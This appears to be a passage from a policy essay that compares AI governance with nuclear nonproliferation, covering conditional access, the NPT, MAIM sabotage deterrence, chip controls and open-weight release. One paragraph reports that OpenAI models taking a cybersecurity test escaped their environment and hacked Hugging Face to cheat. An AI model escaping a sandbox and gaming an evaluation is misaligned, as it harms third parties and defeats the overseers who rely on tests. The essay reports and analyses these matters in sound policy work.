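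By November a different company was providing some of that access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November 2026, said the company was supplying advanced cybersecurity models to NATO's core institutions through the alliance's communications agency. NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) adds that OpenAI had given access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and to a Ukrainian ministry defending civilian systems. Participants in an exercise in Tallinn that month used the same programme to build AI agents for cyber operations.

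The number of tokens measures how much NATO used the models but is weak evidence of whether its networks became safer. Other results are more informative. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and fixes for all four are now public. A separate European review used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the projects' maintainers confirmed 95% of the flagged issues they assessed. The review covered source code, not running systems, so it does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. Still, a tool with so few false alarms wastes little of maintainers' time, and the result supports the claim that shared models help partners defend themselves.

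In September, OpenAI pledged $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for defenders in the United States and abroad (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Subsidies help poorer customers who need the tools, and they also win customers before a competitor does.

### European and British alternatives

European governments had begun to reduce their dependence on American technology before the June order. In 2025 the European Commission set aside €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where European companies could train large models. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, a French developer, on infrastructure under French control. Shortly before the order, the Commission announced a plan to rely less on American cloud services, chips and models. CEPA reports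 that even the most pro-technology members of the European Parliament called the order a wake-up call.

Britain has hedged. It has agreements with American developers and has had early access to some of their models for testing. It has also committed up to £500 million to a Sovereign AI Unit that supports British AI companies, and has built a national AI supercomputer in Bristol.

None of this yet compares with Britain's atomic programme of 1947, which aimed to reproduce the whole technology. The American company xAI already had about 200,000 chips at one site in 2025, twice as many as the Commission planned for each gigafactory, and the gigafactories would mostly use American chips. Europe is more likely to get models that are good enough for sensitive government work than models that match the frontier. Such models would still weaken an American threat to cut Europe off. A.J. Bhadelia of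 Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with American technology where they could and "build around" what they could not get. Cohere is a Canadian developer that would benefit from that shift.

### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

The main objection to conditional sharing is that a recipient can use civilian help for military purposes, whatever it has promised. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India made plutonium in that reactor and used it in its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

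Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that this was part of a general pattern. He used the same civilian nuclear agreements as in his work on suppliers, but studied the recipients. After allowing for other influences, he found that countries that had received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme in later years and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk. Fuhrmann concluded that no civilian nuclear help is proliferation-proof.

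In his dissertation, Fuhrmann explains how civilian help could have this effect. Training and equipment make a bomb cheaper and more feasible to build, and they create an organisation of scientists and officials whose skills a weapons programme could use. A government that later feels threatened then has an option that would otherwise have taken years to develop.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's argument in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the same journal. Kroenig's earlier research had linked the danger to a much narrower class of help, such as weapon designs and plants that make bomb material. If Kroenig is right, a supplier can sell reactors and train engineers fairly safely as long as it refuses to sell those plants, but if Fuhrmann is right, the distinction between sensitive and ordinary help gives less protection than it seems to.

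*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), a later study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examined technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It found that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. The agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks for military ones, but its peaceful aid may have helped some countries towards weapons.

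Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes year by year from 1954 to 2000. He counted a country as having a programme if it was running or building a power reactor. Countries with a programme had a 0.51% chance of starting to pursue nuclear weapons in a given year, against 0.20% for the rest. When only working reactors are counted, countries with one were less likely to start than those without, at 0.17% against 0.25%.

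Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have both reactors and the means to make a bomb. Once Miller allowed for this, most of the apparent effect of energy programmes disappeared. In seven of nine versions of the analysis, energy programmes appeared to reduce the risk, but he could not reliably distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine. In one version that pointed the other way, an energy programme multiplied the odds of pursuing weapons by 1.4, while basic industrial capacity multiplied them by about 7.

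These results depend on very few events. Only five countries had an energy programme before they sought weapons (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), and Iran's was dormant at the time. Miller's tests could therefore miss a moderate effect. He acknowledges this, but points out that a large positive effect should still have been detectable, and most of his estimates were small and negative.

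Among countries that sought nuclear weapons, having an energy programme made little difference to success. Four of the nine with a programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. The sample is so small that counting North Korea as having an energy programme changes the rates from about 44% and 38% to 50% and about 29%.

### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann's agreements cover any civilian nuclear help, including research reactors and training, which Miller left out because he was studying power stations. Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. That is a fair criticism of using agreements to measure energy programmes, but it does not show that the other help was harmless. India's plutonium was made in a research reactor, so Miller's measure would exclude it.

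Fuhrmann also found that suppliers favour allies, enemies of their enemies, and even countries already pursuing weapons. Many of these countries have a dangerous rival nearby, which gives them a reason to want a bomb whether or not anyone helps them. Statistical controls for past conflicts and alliances partly account for this, but they cannot account for fears or plans that a government kept to itself. Part of the link that Fuhrmann found may therefore reflect which countries received help rather than the effect of that help.

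Miller's explanation for his result matters most to advocates of conditional access. He argues that power reactors give a country's suppliers a way to watch it and put pressure on it. In sixty declassified assessments, American intelligence underestimated the weapons programmes of countries with power reactors about 15% of the time, compared with about 52% for countries without them. But it overestimated the programmes of countries with reactors about 48% of the time, compared with about 15% for the others, so better access did not simply make the assessments more accurate. Countries seeking weapons were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had an energy programme.

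The pressure can build without a crisis, as it did in Sweden. The Swedish government started a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. It planned to make plutonium as a by-product of generating electricity. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, which Sweden could not put to military use without breaking the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish engineers then found that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States sold that fuel at a low price, partly to encourage this choice, and required inspections. Sweden ended up relying on a supplier that opposed a Swedish bomb.

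Taiwan and South Korea had nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s and gave them up under American pressure. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said they had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada told South Korea that it would get no power reactors unless it dropped its plan for a plant to extract plutonium. Both countries also relied on the United States for their defence, so nuclear fuel was only part of the pressure, and Miller calls these easy cases for his argument.

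The pressure failed elsewhere. France chose reactors that needed no foreign fuel, and the United States did not threaten it. India and Pakistan faced American sanctions in the late 1970s, but Washington waived them when it wanted the two countries' cooperation on other matters. Conditions seem to work when the customer badly needs continued supply, has no other supplier and believes the threat is real.

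Both findings could therefore be true. A country keeps the skills its scientists gain from training, so the supplier has little to withdraw afterwards. A power station that runs on imported fuel needs more every year or two for decades, and the supplier can stop providing it. Handing over an AI model's weights resembles the training, while hosted access resembles the fuel, and the developer's logs are roughly equivalent to inspection. The comparison is imperfect because a hosted model's answers are valuable and the customer keeps them. A customer that used one to find a flaw in a rival's network would still know about the flaw after losing access.

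The risk also depends on how many countries receive help. If some form of help tripled the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme from 0.2% to 0.6%, one recipient's chance over 20 years would rise from about 4% to about 11%. A supplier might accept that for a valuable ally. If it helped thirty countries, however, it should expect about two extra weapons programmes, so exceptions that look safe individually can still produce a bad result overall.

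### Access that can end overnight

The main difficulty for the recipient is that the supplier can withdraw access. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, objected to relying on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". A supplier can cut off a hosted model between one request and the next, immediately disrupting any hospital system or army planning software that depends on it. A nuclear power station, by contrast, can usually run for many months on the fuel already in its reactor, which leaves time to negotiate or find another supplier.

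A country that relies on another for a weapon can lose access to it even when the supplier is an ally. In 1960 Britain cancelled its own long-range missile and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that its bombers could launch. The United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962 because of its cost and failed tests, which put Britain at risk of having nuclear warheads without a good way to deliver them in the years ahead. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had to ask President John F. Kennedy for a replacement, and in a hurried deal Britain got Polaris, a submarine-launched missile that was a better weapon than Skybolt.

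Recipients can partly protect themselves against a cut-off by keeping a second supplier, or an open-weight model good enough to run essential services for a while. They can also ask for a notice period, or for a copy of the weights on secure computers in their own country. Each of these reduces the supplier's leverage, and a copy of the weights could also leak or outlast the alliance. A notice period probably weakens the supplier's position least, since it gives the customer time to prepare but still lets the supplier end access. However, a supplier that discovers an ally passing a model to a rival will want to end access immediately.

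Threats to cut off supply also become less effective with use. Each cut-off gives every customer, including those it did not affect, a reason to pay for an alternative, and the next threat has less effect on customers that have one. The United States kept its influence over Taiwan's nuclear programme partly because it continued to deliver fuel as long as Taiwan complied. A customer that expects to lose access whatever it does has little reason to accept the conditions.

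## The case for limiting the technology to a few states that check one another

Conditions on supply can restrain a customer, but not a rival that can build the technology itself. By the 1960s neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could keep nuclear weapons from the other. They could still help keep them from other countries, and in the middle of the Vietnam War their diplomats worked together to draft the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

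Some people think the great powers should treat frontier AI much the same way. One great power can deter another because a large state has cities, industry and a government to lose, and its enemies know where they are. A terrorist group is harder to deter because it has much less to lose and is more difficult to find. If AI can help such a group make a virus or shut down a power grid, every great power is a possible victim, whichever country built the model. Rivals can therefore agree to stop the technology from spreading even if they agree on little else.

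The danger also grows faster than the number of holders. Two nuclear states make one pair that could go to war, five make ten pairs, nine make 36 and twenty make 190. Many of these pairs are harmless (nobody expects Britain and France to fight), but each new holder has weapons that someone could steal or set off by accident.

Supporters of this position also oppose letting a single state hold the technology. A state with no equal could dominate all the others, so they regard a strong rival as a safeguard. They therefore disagree with people who want the United States to keep as large a lead as possible.

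### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The usual model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states and have different duties.

| | Five recognised holders | All other members |
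|---|---|---|
| Weapons | May keep them, but must not help others get them | Must never make or acquire them |
| Inspection | Voluntary | Compulsory, for all nuclear material |
| Peaceful nuclear technology | Must help to share it | Have a right to use it |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith, with no deadline | Same duty |

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members don't divert material to weapons. At first they mainly visited sites that governments had declared. Iraq, a member, let them visit its declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme, and the inspectors learned the extent of that programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test for traces of nuclear material. Most members have accepted it.

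Inspectors did better in North Korea. In 1992 their samples indicated that the government had made more plutonium than it admitted. But North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, which any member may do on three months' notice, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

President John F. Kennedy said in 1963 that he feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined it; and North Korea. Israel could already assemble a bomb in 1967, so only three of the nine have acquired nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature in 1968. South Africa also built six bombs, but it dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

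That is a much better record than Kennedy expected, though the treaty is only part of the reason. Countries that didn't want a bomb had little to lose by joining, and Taiwan and South Korea gave up their programmes largely because they depended on the United States. But the treaty made abstaining normal and gave each country some assurance that its neighbours were abstaining too.

### An unfair division

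Critics usually object that the treaty gave a permanent privilege to the five recognised nuclear states because they happened to build the bomb early. Indian officials have called this "nuclear apartheid". The five have had more than half a century to negotiate disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but none of the five has given up its arsenal. India stayed outside the treaty, built the bomb and still got American nuclear cooperation, which members had accepted inspections to obtain.

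Defenders reply that a country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have it either, and that the realistic alternative to five recognised holders was perhaps twenty, not zero. In 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, which suggests that most thought it worth keeping. This argument explains why a non-nuclear country might stay in an unequal treaty, but it doesn't excuse the holders for neglecting their own obligations.

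It would be harder to persuade states to accept the same division for AI. A country can prosper without nuclear weapons, as Japan and Germany have, but one without frontier AI may fall behind in medicine, industry and other fields. The states that kept the technology would therefore have to offer the others more than reactors. Several proposals that Hatz reviews are meant to do this. One, called "NPT+", would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits with everyone else.

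According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability would mean. The best-known proposal for AI tries to create the mutual vulnerability that is missing.

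### Superintelligence Strategy

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The strategy combines deterrence between the great powers, nonproliferation towards everyone else, and competition.

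A state that alone had superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals couldn't rely on a promise of good behaviour in either case, but they could damage the project while it was under way. A state that expects them to do so has less reason to start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

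They describe a series of escalating responses. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. It could go on to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres or power stations, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. To keep this escalation from leading to war, they recommend that governments discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and eventually let the other side inspect them.

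Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips as they track bomb material, by licensing sales and checking where the chips are. Companies would guard model weights against theft, including by their own staff. They would also train models to refuse dangerous requests and vet customers who need fewer restrictions.

The competition part covers ordinary national strength. The United States would make more advanced chips at home to reduce its heavy dependence on Taiwan, secure its supply of drones, and attract foreign AI scientists. This is in slight tension with deterrence, because each state is supposed to compete hard, but not so hard that a rival mistakes its progress for a bid for dominance.

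MAIM is partly a prediction that states will behave this way and partly advice on making the result safer. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* treats the two separately, and a reader can accept either without the other. For example, someone could expect sabotage and still think it a terrible way to keep the peace.

### Attacking first instead of retaliating

Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation. If one state launches its missiles, the other still has enough left to destroy the attacker, so neither launches. The retaliating state doesn't need to predict anything, because it responds to an attack that has already happened.

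Under MAIM, the rival has to act before the project succeeds, because a state that already has superintelligence may be able to block any retaliation. MAIM is therefore a threat of preventive attack based on a forecast of what a project will become. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney examine whether MAIM could work as nuclear deterrence has. Their doubts, as Hendrycks and Khoja report them, include whether retaliation would be reliable and whether a victim could tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, needs neither, because a company that keeps losing training runs has a reason to give up even if it never finds out who is responsible.

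The difference also reverses the Cold War rule that protecting weapons adds to stability. Missiles in hardened silos made both sides safer because they could survive a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on data centres that can't. A government that moved its AI chips into a mountain might be protecting them from thieves, but its rivals would have reason to suspect that it was preparing to race without interference.

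Whether the threat would deter anyone depends on conditions that apply to most forms of deterrence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, lists seven. They can be summarized as four questions: whether a state can detect a dangerous project in time, whether both sides know what would trigger an attack, whether the attack would work, and whether the other side believes it would happen.

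### Seeing a dangerous project in time

Large data centres are hard to hide because they cover a lot of ground, use as much electricity as a city and give off heat that satellites can detect. It is much harder to see what the chips inside are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that spies would be looking at the wrong things. Progress also comes from new algorithms and better use of data, which satellites cannot detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts, and senior American officials said it surprised them.

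The critique adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. An agent sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal the results, and the rival may not be able to tell which the agent is doing. Governments that fear sabotage will have a reason to plant false information.

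Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a dash for superintelligence. Or they might miss a new design for AI models and do nothing. A government that knows its rival faces the same uncertainty may decide to strike early, before the rival attacks out of mistaken fear.

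Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but blame the race rather than MAIM. They argue that rivals would be suspicious and poorly informed about each other even without MAIM, which at least includes inspections. They also cite projections that a superintelligence would take months or years to emerge after AI begins to do AI research on its own, which would leave time to respond.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to admit inspectors. MIRI argues that this reasoning is circular. A threat to attack any project that crosses a line is weak if the state making it can't tell when that happens, and it can't tell without the inspectors. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets that are easier to find, such as the rival's other data centres, but that would be far more provocative.

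Visibility looks like the weakest of the four conditions for MAIM. A policy that relies on attacking in time depends on good visibility more than most policies do, although poor visibility would be dangerous without MAIM too. The leading companies already have models stronger than the ones they sell, so a rival can't judge their progress from public releases alone.

### Agreeing where the line is

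Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. This is a sensible place for it, because such a recursion is the most likely way for a small lead to become overwhelming.

MIRI objects that this line comes very late. If a recursion is fast, the other side may have only days or weeks between when the line is crossed and the result. The line is also blurred because AI does a little more of the research with each new model, so a company can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier, at models that could do such research, is also difficult because a model that programs well enough to sell is probably also good at AI research, and developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able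 to do.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive, and no rival has tried to find out. Delaney similarly argues that Russia is more careful about flying into NATO airspace because it can't know exactly which flights would lead an ally to shoot down its aircraft. If talks fail, the first small acts of sabotage would show that a state had gone too far.

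These examples support MAIM less than they seem to. Someone who blacks out a foreign city knows that they have attacked it and is unsure only about the response. But a government whose companies gradually automate research might not know that it had done anything to provoke an attack, and might see the first sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

MIRI would instead draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders could check this far more easily, and there would be more time to respond. But it would also hold back useful AI, so governments and companies would resist it. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier lines once inspections make them enforceable.

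### Stopping the project

Attackers have many ways to damage an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja point to lax security at most laboratories and to a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. Delaney lists options of increasing severity, including cyberattacks, hiring criminals to cut cables, killing researchers, and bombing data centres. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across the continent.

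Anything short of the worst options might not stop a project. Developers watch a training run closely and save copies as they go, so they can return to the last good one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games on AI that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both down but did not stop either.

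In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a state, that stopping is worth 0, and that sabotage works 80% of the time. If a sabotaged state ends up no worse off than one that stopped, racing is worth 20 on average (0.2 × 100), so the state races. If a sabotaged state also loses 20 in ruined equipment and wasted money, racing is worth 20 − 0.8 × 20 = 4, still better than stopping. The state stops only if it would lose more than 25 from being sabotaged. If success is worth 1,000, as it might be if the prize is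 lasting dominance, that loss must exceed 250.

A deterring state therefore has to either make sabotage almost certain to work or threaten harm well beyond the project. MIRI thinks states can't make sabotage that reliable, and that threatening wider harm is much more dangerous because it would mean attacking things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If rivals mainly threaten the riskiest methods, it has a reason to choose safer ones. And if it keeps hardening its data centres and refusing inspection, its rivals learn what it intends. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a means of delay, but delay is much less than the "assured" malfunction that MAIM is named for. A war might also start when rivals learn what such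 a state intends.

### Believing the threat

Threatening to bomb data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia means threatening to attack a nuclear power on its own territory. Delaney considers a case in which the United States is in the lead and China is the attacker. He estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to end its position as a great power. If it did, he puts the chance that it would attack and delay the American project by at least six months at about 60%. He gives the same chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

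The figures are one researcher's judgement, but the reasons behind them are useful. China would fear retaliation, and might prefer to copy American models and stay a few months behind. American officials might think China was bluffing, since it did not follow through on many of its past "final warnings". However, a government that expects to lose its sovereignty will take risks it would normally refuse, and most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than win a race for superintelligence. Small attacks could also show that larger ones were possible.

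Rehman and colleagues call a threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that those words describe the attempt to dominate everyone with superintelligence, and that a state sabotaging that attempt would be defending itself. They expect opinion to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may change, but a threat has to be believable when it is made, and a leader whose data centres have been attacked is unlikely to accept that the attacker acted in self-defence.

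Two of the RAND commentators have since proposed the opposite approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Both proposals are closer than MAIM to the Cold War practice of protecting what an enemy might be tempted to attack. They are weak in the case MAIM was designed for, because a rival convinced that the first superintelligence will decide everything would see a well-protected American project as a greater threat than a vulnerable one.

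### The Secure Chips Agreement

A second proposal follows the NPT's bargain but leaves out the threats of sabotage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that follow common safety rules. A new International AI Agency would help write the rules and check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for the NPT.

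A member would have to regulate its AI developers to the agency's standard and keep track of its chips. In return, it could buy as many chips as it liked and would have some assurance that no other country was secretly training dangerous models or attracting companies with looser rules. A state that failed the checks would lose access to chips until it complied.

Belfield proposes building the system in four stages. First, each advanced chip would get an identity number and an entry in a register, which could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Second, auditors would make random checks, and whoever last signed for a missing chip would be responsible for it. Third, new chips would have built-in security features. Members would wait until the last stage to cut off states that stayed outside the agency.

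The leverage comes from how few companies make these chips. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. The controls would also be narrow, covering about 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced.

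Belfield concedes that critics could call the agreement unfair for the same reasons as the NPT, and that big buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. But strict American export controls already exist and would probably continue. An agreement that lets a country earn access is better than a ban, even for China.

That answer is weaker than it was. Since January 2026 the United States has considered sales of some advanced chips to China case by case, without asking China to regulate its AI companies in exchange. If China joined, it might now be accepting foreign inspectors to get chips, some of which it can obtain without them. The answer also deals only with access to the chips, since the countries that make them would still decide who had passed. Those countries would at least have to follow the rules themselves, whereas the NPT's five recognised nuclear-weapon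 states don't have to accept inspection.

Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin as a group of American allies, without China. It would then be closer to conditional supply than to a bargain between rivals, and it could not stop China from passing on its own technology. Chip controls do nothing about open-weight models that are already on the internet, and the best of those are Chinese. Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists would require Beijing to agree not to publish models above some level of danger. China's draft export rules would instead let open-source releases continue.

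## The case for spreading the technology widely or putting it under common control

The proposals so far all let some government or company deny a technology to everyone else. Two groups of critics think nobody should have that power. Advocates of wide release would publish the technology so that nobody could withhold it, while advocates of common control would put it under an international body to prevent anyone from building it alone. These aims conflict in practice because an international body cannot control a file that anyone can download.

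### The argument for wide release

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case for wide release in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They worry less about a runaway superintelligence than about terrorists and others who misuse AI, and about companies and governments that gather too much power. Keeping the best AI in a few hands, they argue, adds to that power.

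Concentrating AI development in a few companies also creates a technical weakness. If thousands of applications run on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw in the model can exploit it in all of them. Computer worms did great damage in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees can study those models closely enough to make them safer.

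Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because the harm often doesn't show in the request. A persuasive email, for example, could be for an advertising campaign or a fraud. Email filters and browsers can stop the fraud later, whether a person or a model wrote the message. To guard against biological weapons, they would put checks on purchases of dangerous materials and equipment. They call this approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage instead of trying to keep the tool from everyone who might misuse it.

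Defenders need powerful tools for that work. Automated programs have long been better than people at finding software flaws, and anyone can download them. In their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these programs ended up helping defenders, partly because a company can test its own systems from the inside.

The follow-up also argues that denying others the technology would fail anyway. Nuclear controls could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and still required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes force. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so controls on AI could delay its spread by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license each new model, then restrict open weights, and perhaps eventually limit where AI researchers could move.

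Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments have done so little of what they recommend. A president can order a company to withhold a model, but making schools, hospitals and power grids harder to attack takes legislation, money and cooperation among many separate bodies. They don't think the US federal government is good at that. This is a serious problem for their position, because if governments are unlikely to build resilience, a policy of releasing models and relying on resilience may release the models without that protection in place.

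*AI as Normal Technology* also sets military AI aside. Its case for openness is about medicine, business and crime, so it gives a government little help in deciding whether to publish a model that is good at choosing targets. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to promote open release cautiously and be ready to change course.

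### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because the evidence was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company's systems.

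A hosted model with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders could have done the same job, so the episode doesn't prove that weights have to be public. But Hugging Face needed help quickly, and it didn't have to ask anyone for permission to use GLM-5.2.

Z.ai had released that model the day after the American order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models, and advertised it as available across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that denying access pushes customers towards Chinese open models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the share of Chinese open models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and low prices may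 explain more of the rise than American controls do.

### Release cannot be undone

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that the developer then loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Uren cites research from May 2026 that found the safeguards on open-weight models quick and easy to remove.

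Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, doubt that defenders could keep up, because they think some technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to use than to defend against. Defending against biological weapons is harder partly because it takes time. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but scientists have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine, and then people have to take it. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about software tools may therefore hold for hacking but not for biology.

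Defenders of open release reply that a new model should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with the internet and existing models. If last year's open model gives the same dangerous advice, withholding this year's prevents no harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

The test is sensible for a single release, but each release also raises the baseline against which the next is judged. If each new open model makes a certain kind of attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous model, no single release looks alarming, but after twenty releases the attack is about 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

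DeepSeek now uses something close to this test. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports on a risk policy that the company summarised on 3 December 2026. It covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with those that already exist:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish it after the relevant safety tests.
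- **L2:** The model equals or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the best hosted ones. DeepSeek must analyse the risks further and reduce them, and its ethics committee must approve publication.
- **L3:** The model equals or beats the best hosted models. DeepSeek may publish it only if tests show that the remaining risk is comfortably below the company's limit.

DeepSeek tests the models without its hosted service's safeguards, because these safeguards don't come with the weights. It says it still favours open release, which it thinks helps research and strengthens society's defences. But the tiers move when any company publishes a stronger model, so a model that would have needed the committee's approval last month may now need only the ordinary tests. The committee's members also come from within DeepSeek, which invites outside experts when it sees a need.

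### Why Chinese companies publish their models

Chinese developers have had practical reasons to publish their models' weights. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in late 2025 that companies did so to contribute to research and to win acceptance abroad, and that Z.ai had to do it for now if people were to use its models. Sharma (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Alibaba's free Qwen models bring customers to its paid cloud service. The Chinese government has also promoted AI as a public good for all countries, and open models fit that message.

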